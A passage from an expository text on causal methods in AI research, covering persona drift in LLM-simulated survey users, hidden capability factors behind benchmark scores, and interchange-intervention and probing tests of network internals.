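where b reflects how plausible the persona was at the start and γ how informative the examples are. The exponent is the departure from strict Bayesian inference. If α is 0, every example counts equally, and if it is larger, each further example counts for less. With invented values of b = −4 and γ = 1, the persona becomes the likelier one after 4 examples if α is 0, and after 16 if α is 0.5. A version of the formula with one more term, for direct changes to the network's internal activations, predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

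That is good evidence that a model can infer a persona gradually from its context, though it covers only small models and personas that are either present or absent. It is enough for the argument about user drift, which requires P(h | a, L) to change with a but doesn't require the inference to be exactly Bayesian.

### Questions that the treatment should not affect

Nobody can observe all of H, but a researcher can ask the simulated user about parts of it. Lin and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology, the negative control outcome. Suppose people who had a flu vaccine also have fewer car accidents. The vaccine can't have prevented the accidents, so the vaccinated people were probably more careful to begin with.

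A negative control for a simulated user must meet two requirements. The treatment must not affect the answer in a real person, and the answer must depend on the hidden traits that might bias the main result. In the coaching example, a man's race meets the first requirement but probably not the second, because the model could simulate a much fitter man of the same race. Whether he has ever run a marathon would meet both.

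To measure drift, Lin and colleagues compare the answers in the two arms by their total variation distance (TVD). With W for the answer to the control question, it is

TVD = ½ Σ_w |P(w | A = 1, L) − P(w | A = 0, L)|

Suppose the users in one arm are 50 percent Republicans, 30 percent Democrats and 20 percent independents, and the shares in the other arm are 30, 45 and 25 percent. The TVD is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20, so 20 percent of the users in one arm would have to change their answer for the two arms to match. A TVD of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

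Lin and colleagues warn that small samples inflate the TVD, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. If users in both arms answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, there is no drift, but the expected TVD is about 0.10 with 30 answers per arm and about 0.25 with 5. Averaging over many personas makes the figure more stable but does not reduce the bias.

The bias also depends on how predictable the answers are. If 95 percent of them are "yes" in both arms, the expected TVD with 30 answers is only about 0.04. A longer description may make a user's answers more predictable, so the TVD could fall as a researcher adds traits even if there was never any drift. Comparing two groups of users who received the same treatment would show how much of the TVD is due to chance. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*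 (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) calls such a comparison a precondition for interpreting any difference between copies of a persona.

### Fixing the traits in both arms

Lin and colleagues try to reduce drift by making the description more specific. The procedure is a loop.

1. Run every persona many times under both treatments, and record the main outcome and the negative controls.
2. Calculate the TVD for each persona. Stop if the average is below a chosen threshold.
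3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users about some further traits, again in both arms.
4. For each persona, pick one of the recorded sets of answers at random from the two arms together, and add it to the description.
5. Start again with the longer description, which is the same in both arms, and without the earlier conversations.

In the coaching example, step 4 would make each persona an athlete with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.4. On average, 40 of 100 personas would become athletes, who rate the technical coach 1 point higher, and 60 would become less active men, who rate the coaches equally. The estimated effect would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is correct. This assumes that the model keeps to the description and that no other relevant trait shifts.

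Lin and colleagues add traits in small batches instead of all at once. Long descriptions take a lot of compute to process and can make a model perform worse, and each fixed answer may narrow the range of people the simulation covers.

### Drift in six models

The tests covered a survey and two kinds of recommendation, for books and for films.

| | Survey | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A statement that border security should be a top concern, or one that enforcement should come second to reform | A chatbot that discusses a title with a positive bias, or one with a negative bias |
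| Outcome | Whether reducing illegal immigration is a high priority | How likely the user is to read or watch the title, from 1 to 4 |
| Negative controls | Citizenship, ideology, party, race, and the priority of five other policies | Citizenship, ideology, party, race, and whether the user had already heard of the title |

Each description began with only an age and a sex, taken from a real respondent. Lin and colleagues then added traits two at a time, starting with six demographic ones: region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance. The next traits came from 20 questions that a language model had written for the particular setting, such as whether the user works in an industry that employs many immigrants, or reads reviews before choosing a book. They put each question in a separate branch of the conversation so no answer could influence another.

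The simulated users ran on GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Qwen3-30B. Each setting had 100 personas with 30 trials each, and every trial included both treatments. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which had only 10 personas with 5 trials each, so its results are much less certain and its TVD has the largest upward bias.

Before any traits were added, the negative controls differed considerably between the arms in most settings. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, which showed very little difference in the film test. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two models, the oldest and smallest, are worse at inferring a person from context. In a separate check on the book test, they were also the worst at recalling their own descriptions after the conversation. But in the survey, Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model,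 so the evidence that better models drift more is weak.

Adding traits eventually lowered the TVD in the survey. For several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, it first rose as region, income, education and marital status were added, then fell once the description included religion, and fell further with the targeted questions. Results in the recommendation tests were more mixed. Gemma-4-31B improved for both books and films, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B for books, and both versions of Qwen3 for films, while GPT-OSS-20B barely changed.

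The estimated treatment effects also moved during the first few rounds and then settled. This supports the view that drift had distorted the estimates, because adding traits should not have changed them much if the two arms had contained the same people from the start. Gemini 3 Flash was unusual in the survey because its estimated effect began close to zero and ended at zero. Lin and colleagues think the most likely reason is its training to stay neutral on sensitive topics.

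They conclude that researchers should add traits relevant to the treatment and outcome after generic demographics. The initial rise in TVD is a good reason not to rely on demographics alone. The evidence for targeted traits is weaker because they were always added last, when the description already contained eight traits. The later fall in TVD may therefore be partly due to the description's length. Adding the same traits in random order would separate the effect of their relevance from the effect of length.

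### Where the diagnosis can fail

A low TVD may only mean that the controls were insensitive. In the book test, some models' answers about race or citizenship hardly differed between the arms, while the estimated effect kept changing as the description grew. Refusals, which Lin and colleagues recorded as "unknown", can also hide drift. If 90 percent of users in each arm refuse to answer, the TVD can't exceed 0.10, even if the other users' answers don't overlap at all between the arms. GPT-OSS-20B refused often in some settings.

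A high TVD can mislead in the other direction. One of the survey's controls was the priority given to dealing with terrorism, and one of the two statements justified border security on national security grounds. A real person who read that statement might well give terrorism a higher priority, so this control probably fails the first requirement.

Even real people's answers about themselves depend on what they have just been asked. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the general question came first and at 0.67 when it came second. The right target for controls like these may be how much real people's answers shift, which need not be zero.

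Lin and colleagues don't promise that the loop removes all the bias. Describing a trait in a prompt differs from selecting people who have it, and unmeasured traits can still shift. The loop can also make the two arms more alike while both move away from the original population. In the survey, some characteristics of Gemma-4-31B's users changed over the rounds.

Saying that a simulated user has no preference often fails to keep the user's choices from shifting when an unrelated trait changes. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices changed as well, such as the choice between a tangerine and a pewter phone case. They counted a shift when the total variation distance exceeded 0.15. When the description gave a definite preference, such as for muted colours, the choice shifted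 in at most 3.6 percent of 477 test scenarios for each of five models. When the description said that the user had no preference, the choice shifted in 38 to 76 percent of the scenarios.

The failure can bias a treatment effect. In 60 simulated investment decisions, the prompt said that the user didn't care about colour and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. A taste for risk raised the probability of choosing the more volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when it had the muted one. These are averages, and only three of the five models had a large gap between the two effects. Two of those three correctly reported at least 97 percent of the time that the user didn't care about colour. So a simulated user can answer a question about a trait correctly and still act as though the trait had changed, which is a problem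 for any diagnosis based on such questions.

Stating a definite preference also has a drawback. When the description said the user liked muted colours, one model's response to the risk attitude fell to 82 percent of its original size.

### The price of a soft drink

Lin and colleagues build on *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023, revised 2025), which found the same problem in market research. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They asked about 1,000 Americans the same question. The people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at medium prices.

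Gui and Toubia then asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for a competing product and for the shopper's last purchase, as well as a later expiry date. These details tend to go together in real shops, but an experiment that changes only the price should not change them.

They attribute this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that someone set the price at random, which calls for P(Y | do(price)), or that the shopper happened to find it at that price, which calls for P(Y | price). These two probabilities differ, so a model given the same wording for both can't get both right, however capable it is.

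Their results also show that adding details can be risky. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought the Coke if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refused it. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. In another test, Gui and Toubia added personal characteristics. The average error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 0.225 with 14 demographic traits to 0.097 after they added a measure of how readily the person spends money, then rose to 0.193 with 30 traits. The repair loop could have the same side effect, and its TVD would not reveal this, because a trait that is equally exaggerated in both arms creates no difference between them.

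Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment's design, including that the price is random and the range it is drawn from. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tried, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. After they trained that model further on the human answers, revealing the design in both training and testing still lowered the error from 0.134 to 0.113. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do, which may account for some of the improvement.

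### Comparisons with human experiments

Even without drift, simulated effects still have to be compared with human ones. In the best-known comparison, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or beating the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation remained high for experiments published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results.

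Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones even when every estimate is far off. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulated ones are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. According to the economist Bickley, who discussed the version of the study that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects. User drift could inflate effects like this, but so could other faults, such as simulated people paying closer attention to a message than real people do. To test directly whether drift is responsible, researchers could run the repair loop on these experiments and check whether the estimates shrink towards the human results.

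Other comparisons are less favourable. Gui and Toubia mention 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations reproduced only about half of the average effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Simulations may therefore be worse at predicting who responds to a treatment than whether people respond on average.

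The difference between two copies of a persona corresponds to the average effect among all real people who fit its description, so a human experiment can test it by randomising people who fit. Kutzner and colleagues propose comparing the simulation with such an experiment on both the average effect and the order in which different groups respond. They think these simulations can currently support rough magnitudes at most, which is enough to choose the more promising of several messages for a proper trial.

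*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls the replacement of human subjects unreliable and mainly studies ways to use a model's predictions without replacing them. One such design randomises a small sample of people, simulates each of them under both treatments, and also simulates a much larger group from the same population. The estimate is

human effect in the sample + (simulated effect in the large group − simulated effect in the sample)

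Suppose the people in the sample show an effect of 3 points, while the simulated effect is 7 points for those people and 6 for the large group. The estimate is 3 + (6 − 7) = 2. If the sample is random, the two simulated effects are equal on average, so user drift doesn't bias the result even if it doubles both. The simulation makes the estimate more precise only if it predicts people's responses reasonably well, and a poor simulation can make the estimate less precise than the human data alone.

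## Hidden capabilities behind benchmark scores

Researchers can ask a simulated user whether he has run a marathon, but they can't learn how well a model reasons by asking it. They infer this from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that the scores have hidden common causes. In the earlier cases, a hidden common cause interfered with measuring something else, but here researchers want to measure the hidden causes themselves.

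### Scores as weighted sums

Psychologists developed the factor model to study human intelligence. It treats every test score as a weighted sum of a few capabilities plus noise. With two capabilities, the score on test j is

Y_j = λ_j1 H₁ + λ_j2 H₂ + U_j

Analysts usually measure each capability in standard deviations from the average model. The weight λ_j1, called a loading, is then the number of points that one extra standard deviation of H₁ adds to score j. U_j stands for luck and anything only test j measures. The graph has arrows from the capabilities to the tests and none between the tests, so all correlation between scores comes from the capabilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with people taking tests mathematical, not cognitive. The method needs scores that vary together, and it works the same way whatever produces them.

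*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to language models. The team took the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. Three factors explained 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. The first author had labelled each task with the ability it seemed to need, and the team used these labels to help name the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

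The fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Their comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and the usual minimum is 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way. But the task with the highest loading on "reasoning" was TruthfulQA, which the first author had labelled as a test of knowledge. The factor also depends largely on two closely related models, both versions of InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. No other model scored above 1.04. These two models contribute 78 percent of the sum of squared scores for all 29 models (22.5 of 28.8). Anything else that set them apart from the rest would also have looked like reasoning.

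### The same scores from different capabilities

Correlations between scores can't determine what the factors are. In the invented example below, two analysts each use two uncorrelated capabilities to explain scores on the same three tests. The cells show the loadings and omit the noise.

| Test | Analyst 1: knowledge | Analyst 1: reasoning | Analyst 2: general ability | Analyst 2: leaning towards calculation |
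|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 0 | 8 | −6 |
| Science | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Maths | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The second analyst has defined her capabilities from his:

general ability = 0.8 × knowledge + 0.6 × reasoning

leaning = −0.6 × knowledge + 0.8 × reasoning

For a model with knowledge 1 and reasoning 2, the first analyst predicts scores above the average by 10 points on trivia, 8 + 12 = 20 on science and 20 on maths. The second analyst gives the same model general ability 2 and leaning 1, so she predicts 16 − 6 = 10, 20 and 12 + 8 = 20. Their predictions also match for every other model. Her capabilities, like his, are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, so no correlation in the data favours either account. She has rotated his axes, and any other angle would have worked as well. Testing more models would not help to choose between the accounts, just as a longer log did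 not help when the difficulty column was missing.

Rotation also changes how much each factor seems to matter. Measured by the sum of squared loadings, knowledge accounts for 164 units of variance and reasoning for 136 under one rotation, while general ability accounts for 200 and leaning for 100 under the other. Only the total of 300 is fixed. Burnell and colleagues found that a second rotation rule gave very similar factors, but this is weak evidence that the factors are real, because both rules are designed to produce solutions in which each test loads heavily on few factors.

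A training experiment does not necessarily settle the dispute. Suppose new training adds 6 points on science, 10 on maths and none on trivia. The first analyst concludes that reasoning rose by 1, while the second concludes that general ability rose by 0.6 and leaning by 0.8, which fits equally well. The result favours the first analyst only if there is reason to think the training changed a single capability.

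### What can fix the factors

One remedy is to know some loadings in advance. If we know that trivia questions require no reasoning, their reasoning loading must be zero, which allows only the first analyst's axes (or the same axes with a sign reversed). But that zero has to come from knowledge of the test, because the second analyst's table also has a zero, for science.

Another remedy uses the shape of the distributions. Suppose every model is either 1 above or 1 below average in knowledge and, independently, either 1 above or 1 below average in reasoning. The second analyst will find that every model with general ability 1.4 has a leaning of exactly 0.2. General ability and leaning are uncorrelated but not independent, so she can tell that she has mixed two independent capabilities. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the axes that remove this dependence. It fails if the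 capabilities follow normal distributions, because rotating independent normal variables produces independent normal variables.

ICA assumes that the capabilities are independent, so it can't be the whole answer if one capability affects another. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, combine it with data from several groups of models. (Jin and Syrgkanis also wrote the study of usage logs.) Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

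1. The same linear map turns capabilities into scores in every group, with no noise added, and different capabilities always give different scores.
2. Within each group, the capabilities follow a linear SCM. Their causal order is the same everywhere, but the strengths of the arrows can vary.
3. The noise terms of the capabilities are independent, and each has a different, non-normal distribution.
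4. There are at least as many groups as capabilities, and the arrows differ enough between groups.
5. ICA works perfectly, which in practice requires a great deal of data.

The theorem then says that one can recover each capability up to a mixture with the capabilities before it in the causal order.

An example with two groups and two capabilities shows why. Suppose H₂ := 2H₁ + U₂ in the first group and H₂ := 0.5H₁ + U₂ in the second. ICA recovers the noise terms as combinations of the scores. One combination, H₁, is the same in both groups apart from its scale, so H₁ must come first in the causal order. The other is H₂ − 2H₁ in the first group and H₂ − 0.5H₁ in the second. These differ only by a multiple of H₁, so removing the component along H₁ leaves the same remainder in both groups.

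The remaining ambiguity affects the arrows. Replacing H₂ with H₂ − H₁ changes the arrows from 2 and 0.5 to 1 and −0.5 but leaves the scores exactly the same. The data therefore determine the difference of 1.5 between the groups, but not the strength or even the sign of either arrow. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) presents a later method for linear models, which also recovers factors only up to a class of equivalent solutions.

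Selecting datasets for particular concepts can give better results. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) considers a general collection of data, such as images, together with collections filtered for a concept, such as dark red objects. It shows that about n + 2 such datasets are enough to recover n simple concepts, each up to its scale and zero point. This requires the concepts to be distinct directions in some hidden representation, and the map from that representation to the data to be smooth and one-to-one. Applying this design to benchmark scores would require groups of models already selected for a capability such as reasoning, which is what the researcher is trying to measure.

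### Three capabilities from a leaderboard

Jin and colleagues applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published the scores of 4,576 open models on six benchmarks: IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (hard maths problems), GPQA (science questions), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions). Three components captured about 97 percent of the variance in the scores, so the researchers looked for three capabilities.

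Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, meaning that someone has trained an existing model further. A strong base model tends to make all its descendants strong at everything. With B for the base model, the graph is

B → H₁, H₂, H₃;  H₁ → H₂ → H₃;  H₁ → H₃

and each capability can affect every score. B is a confounder of the capabilities, and Jin and colleagues deal with it by analysing the descendants of each base model separately, much as one would compare questions of equal difficulty.

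The procedure has three steps.

1. Run ICA on the scores within each base model's group.
2. Put the three noise terms of each group in some order, and extract the shared capabilities one at a time, as in the example with two groups.
3. Repeat this for every possible ordering, since ICA returns the noise terms in no particular order. With six orderings in each of four groups, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Keep the one whose noise terms come closest to being independent.

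| Base model | H₁ → H₂ | H₂ → H₃ | H₁ → H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

They interpret H₁ as general capability, H₂ as instruction following and H₃ as advanced mathematical reasoning.

The measure of misfit is 0 if the noise terms are fully independent, and it came to 0.04. Because the measure is built from squares, even a small value can reflect a sizeable correlation. For Llama 3 8B, the published covariances imply a correlation of about 0.39 between two noise terms that should be uncorrelated. The fitted model also reproduces the ICA results with a relative error of 16 to 23 percent, and it explains MuSR poorly.

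The choice of base models also makes the fit look better. Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common base models, kept the five whose scores varied in similar directions, and dropped Qwen2 7B because the causal model fitted better without it. Running the same search on shuffled scores would show how small a misfit can arise by chance.

### The measurements and their names

Each capability is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and its name doesn't always fit the weights. H₃ is almost exactly the MATH score. H₂, "instruction following", is 0.93 times the IFEval score plus 0.77 times the MATH score, minus smaller multiples of the other four. So if two models differ only in their MATH scores, the one that is better at maths counts as better at instruction following. H₁ matches BBH and MMLU-Pro equally well (R² of 0.96 for both), so "knowledge" would be as good a name for it as "general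 reasoning".

The arrows also depend on a convention. Each capability can be mixed with earlier ones without worsening the fit to the data, so Jin and colleagues chose the mixture that brought each capability closest to a single benchmark. Another choice would fit the scores equally well but lower all four H₂ → H₃ arrows by 0.3, to −0.03, 0.01, 0.29 and 0.24, and H₂ would then also affect the MATH score directly. The data therefore can't show whether following instructions improves a model's mathematics or only its score, for instance because the model presents answers in the required format. Jin and colleagues warn that gains on MATH may partly reflect better instruction following. The arrows are larger for Qwen than for Llama whichever mixture is chosen.

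Other checks gave mixed results. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, H₁ changed from a general capability into a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills, while H₂ and H₃ stayed much the same. They also analysed three sets of maths questions from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, using different base models. The misfit was only 0.02, half that of the main result, but the first capability in the causal order was close to college maths, and elementary and high-school maths came after it. They call this counterintuitive, and it is a good reason not to treat a small misfit as proof of a causal order.

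### Changing a capability by training

Developers cannot set a capability directly. They can train a model on more instructions, reward it for following them, or train it on the test itself. All three may raise its IFEval score by the same amount but affect its maths performance differently. "Raise instruction following" therefore refers to several treatments, which violates the consistency assumption.

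Jin and colleagues carried out one such intervention by fine-tuning four base models on the instructions in IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4, and then measuring all six scores again. The last column below, which is not from their paper, applies their published weights to the changes in the scores. For Llama 3 8B, for example, the changes amount to a rise of about 35 in H₂, and 35 × 0.27 is about 9.

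| Base model | IFEval | MATH | Change in MATH | Change implied by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 to 50 | 5 to 5 | 0 | about +9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 to 50 | 23 to 28 | +5 | about +12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 to 55 | 29 to 32 | +3 | about +12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 to 63 | 13 to 12 | −1 | Not in the graph |

Some results fit the graph. Maths improved in the Qwen models but not in Llama, and BBH, which should depend mainly on H₁, moved by no more than 3 points in any model. But the gains in maths were less than half as large as the graph implies, possibly because the models were trained on IFEval's own instructions, which may have raised their IFEval scores more than their general ability to follow instructions. The arrows out of H₁ remain untested, because fine-tuning on BBH barely improved even the BBH score.

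Ordinary fine-tuning offers another explanation for the arrow from H₂ to H₃. Many people train models on a mixture of instructions and maths problems, and a good mixture will improve both skills even if neither affects the other:

H₂ ← training mixture → H₃

Comparing models with the same base does not remove this confounder. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the same leaderboard and found that who contributed a model accounted for about 9 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 4 percent for its architecture. They also estimated how different kinds of training relate to the results specific to each benchmark. When a kind of training was associated with clearly higher or lower IFEval-specific results, its association with MATH-specific results was in the same direction. Either a causal arrow between the two capabilities or a shared training mixture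 would produce that pattern.

### Leaked questions and missing models

If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score can rise without any change in capability. When questions from two benchmarks leak together, both scores rise in the same models, and the leak will appear as a shared capability in a factor analysis. Jin and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the scores differed sharply between models uploaded in 2023 and those uploaded in 2024. They relate this to earlier evidence that training on test tasks became more common after November 2023, though the mix of base models may also have changed.

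Missing models cause a different problem. Suppose that half of all models are strong at maths, half are strong at following instructions, and the two skills are unrelated. If contributors upload every model except those that are weak at both, the skills will have a correlation of −0.5 on the leaderboard, because being uploaded is a collider (it depends on both skills) and the leaderboard shows only uploaded models.

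One of Jin's robustness checks has the same flaw. They removed models whose average score was below that of their base model, to test whether the structure held when fine-tuning was competent. The misfit rose from 0.04 to 0.13, and the arrow from H₂ to H₃ no longer had the same sign in all four groups. They still consider the overall pattern unchanged, and attribute the worse fit to the smaller variance in BBH and MMLU-Pro. But the average score is also a collider, so filtering on it may have worsened the fit.

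Jin and colleagues point out that if researchers prefer Qwen for maths projects, that preference confounds a comparison of fine-tuning gains between Qwen and Llama. It could also help to explain why the H₂ → H₃ arrow is larger for Qwen.

### One factor or several

Work from 2026 has not settled how many capabilities underlie benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variance. The first component in Jin's data explained a similar share, 76 percent. The one-factor and three-factor results differ mainly because the studies used different rules for how many factors to keep. Jin and colleagues kept components until they covered 95 percent of the variance, whereas the newer analysis kept only factors larger than random data would produce.

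The dominant factor in benchmark scores may reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the explained variance and correlated with model size (R² = 0.47). Kearns then made size a cause of the capabilities and replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. This model produced three factors in place of the dominant one, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size.

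The thesis contains evidence against that conclusion. With the curve but without size, the split was 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve accounted for nearly all of the effect. Even if a factor correlates with size, it could be a real capability that larger models have more of. Kearns presents the model as purely observational and makes no causal claim for it.

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using answers to individual questions. They fixed many loadings at zero in advance, so that a question could depend only on its own benchmark's factor, a general factor or both. They prefer a structure with one general factor and six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, but a structure in which the general factor causes the benchmark factors reached 0.94. The two structures imply very different effects of raising general ability, and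 the data hardly distinguish them. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. In every structure, some questions remained correlated in ways the factors did not explain.

The choice of structure affects which models rank at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, adjusted for size, training type and contributor, about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1 percent stayed in that group.

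A more direct approach is to disturb the network and see which scores change together. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) does this at several strengths and describes the changes in terms of factual knowledge, deductive reasoning and structural analysis. The disturbances are interventions, unlike differences between models on a leaderboard. However, the three capabilities come from judges' ratings of how much of each a task requires. The experiment therefore shows how the scores respond to the disturbance but can't confirm that the network contains three corresponding parts.

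## Looking for the hidden variable inside the network

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations as it processes a question. These activations may reveal a variable that is missing from the behavioural data, such as a partial sum or an early estimate of the answer. But an activation can contain information that the rest of the network does not use, so researchers also need to change the variable and see what happens to the output.

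### Swapping in a value from another input

The framework for such tests is causal abstraction. A small causal model is an abstraction of a network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers and always gets the sum right. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

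H := x₁ + x₂,  Y := H + x₃

Researchers often look for a candidate location for H by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from activations. Suppose a probe can predict H from a hidden unit L. The test then has four steps.

1. Run the causal model on 1, 3, 5. H is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. H is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Go back to the first input but set H to 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
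4. Do the same in the network: record L while it processes 4, 5, 6, insert that value while it processes 1, 3, 5, and let the later layers continue.

If the network outputs 14, that is evidence that L plays the part of H. An output of 9 would mean that L makes no difference here, 10 would mean that it holds the third number, and 12 would mean that it holds only the first. The swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every answer right without swaps and still score badly on it. The two inputs in a pair should also give H different values. Swapping L from 2, 2, 6 into 1, 3, 5 leaves H at 4, so the causal model predicts 9, the same output as if L had no effect.

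A variable may be spread over several neurons, none of which passes the test alone. In this invented example, neuron a holds 2H − x₃, neuron b holds H + 2x₃, and the next layer computes (a + 3b)/5, which equals H + x₃.

| | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Run on 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| First run with a swapped | 12 | 14 | 10.8 |
| First run with b swapped | 3 | 21 | 13.2 |
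| First run with (2a + b)/5 swapped | 13 | 19 | 14 |

The quantity (2a + b)/5 equals H, and swapping it gives the right output. We find it by rotating the axes, as with the factors behind benchmark scores, but here we can use the swaps to distinguish some rotations from others. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, in which a program adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the outputs that the causal model predicts.

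### Readable variables that do little

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask why some readable directions hardly affect the output. They pushed activations along directions associated with 50 concepts in four models. For a small push, the change in the probability of the concept's words is approximately the product of three quantities:

- how much the push changes the network's output scores at all
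- how responsive the concept's words are in this context
- how well the changes in the scores line up with those words

The second quantity depends on how likely the words already are. Suppose the concept has a single word, and the push raises that word's score by 0.1 before the network converts scores to probabilities. If the word's probability is p, it rises by about 0.1 × p(1 − p). The same push therefore adds about 1.6 percentage points when p is 0.2 but only about 0.01 points when p is 0.001.

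Low values of the first two quantities reduced the effect by 84 and 95 percent respectively, and poor alignment could make a push toward a concept suppress that concept. The output was sensitive to only about 1 percent of the available dimensions, and those dimensions varied with the context. Directions found by probes affected the output only 38 percent more than random directions did. So if a swap has no effect on a few inputs, the network may still use the variable on others.

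### A robot whose path the text leaves out

In natural text nobody knows the full list of hidden variables. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, therefore wrote the SCM themselves. (This is Charles Jin, not the Jin of the leaderboard study.) A robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid, and each action changes the state of the grid:

state after step t := f(state after step t − 1, action t)

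The five actions are move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of a million training texts contains the first grid, the last grid and a program of six to ten actions that leads from one to the other. The states in between are hidden variables. A language model with 350 million parameters, trained on these texts, could eventually write a correct program for 92.4 percent of new pairs of grids.

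Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations after each action to predict where the robot was, which way it faced and whether a rock was in front of it. A high score would not be enough to show that the model itself tracks these facts, because the activations presumably also contain information about the actions, and a powerful probe could learn to work out the robot's path from that.

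Their control uses a second world, M′, in which the actions have exchanged meanings: "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. If the robot starts facing north and the program is "turn right, move", then in the true world, M, it ends up one square to the east, facing east. In M′ it turns left and then right, so it stays on its square facing north. Jin and Rinard relabelled the same programs by the rules of M′ and trained a new probe on the same activations to predict the new labels. Tracking the robot is equally hard in both worlds, so a probe that does all the computation itself should score equally well in both. If the true labels are easier to predict, the language model must have contributed some of the computation.

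Write acc(M, M′) for the accuracy when the language model learned from M and the probe from M′. The effect of the model's training is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

and measuring it directly would mean training a second language model on texts from M′. But M′ only exchanges the names of the actions, so the two mismatched accuracies, acc(M, M′) and acc(M′, M), should be equal. If acc(M, M) is higher than acc(M, M′), it is therefore also higher than acc(M′, M), and training two probes is enough.

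| States | Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 actions | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| After 6 to 10 actions | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
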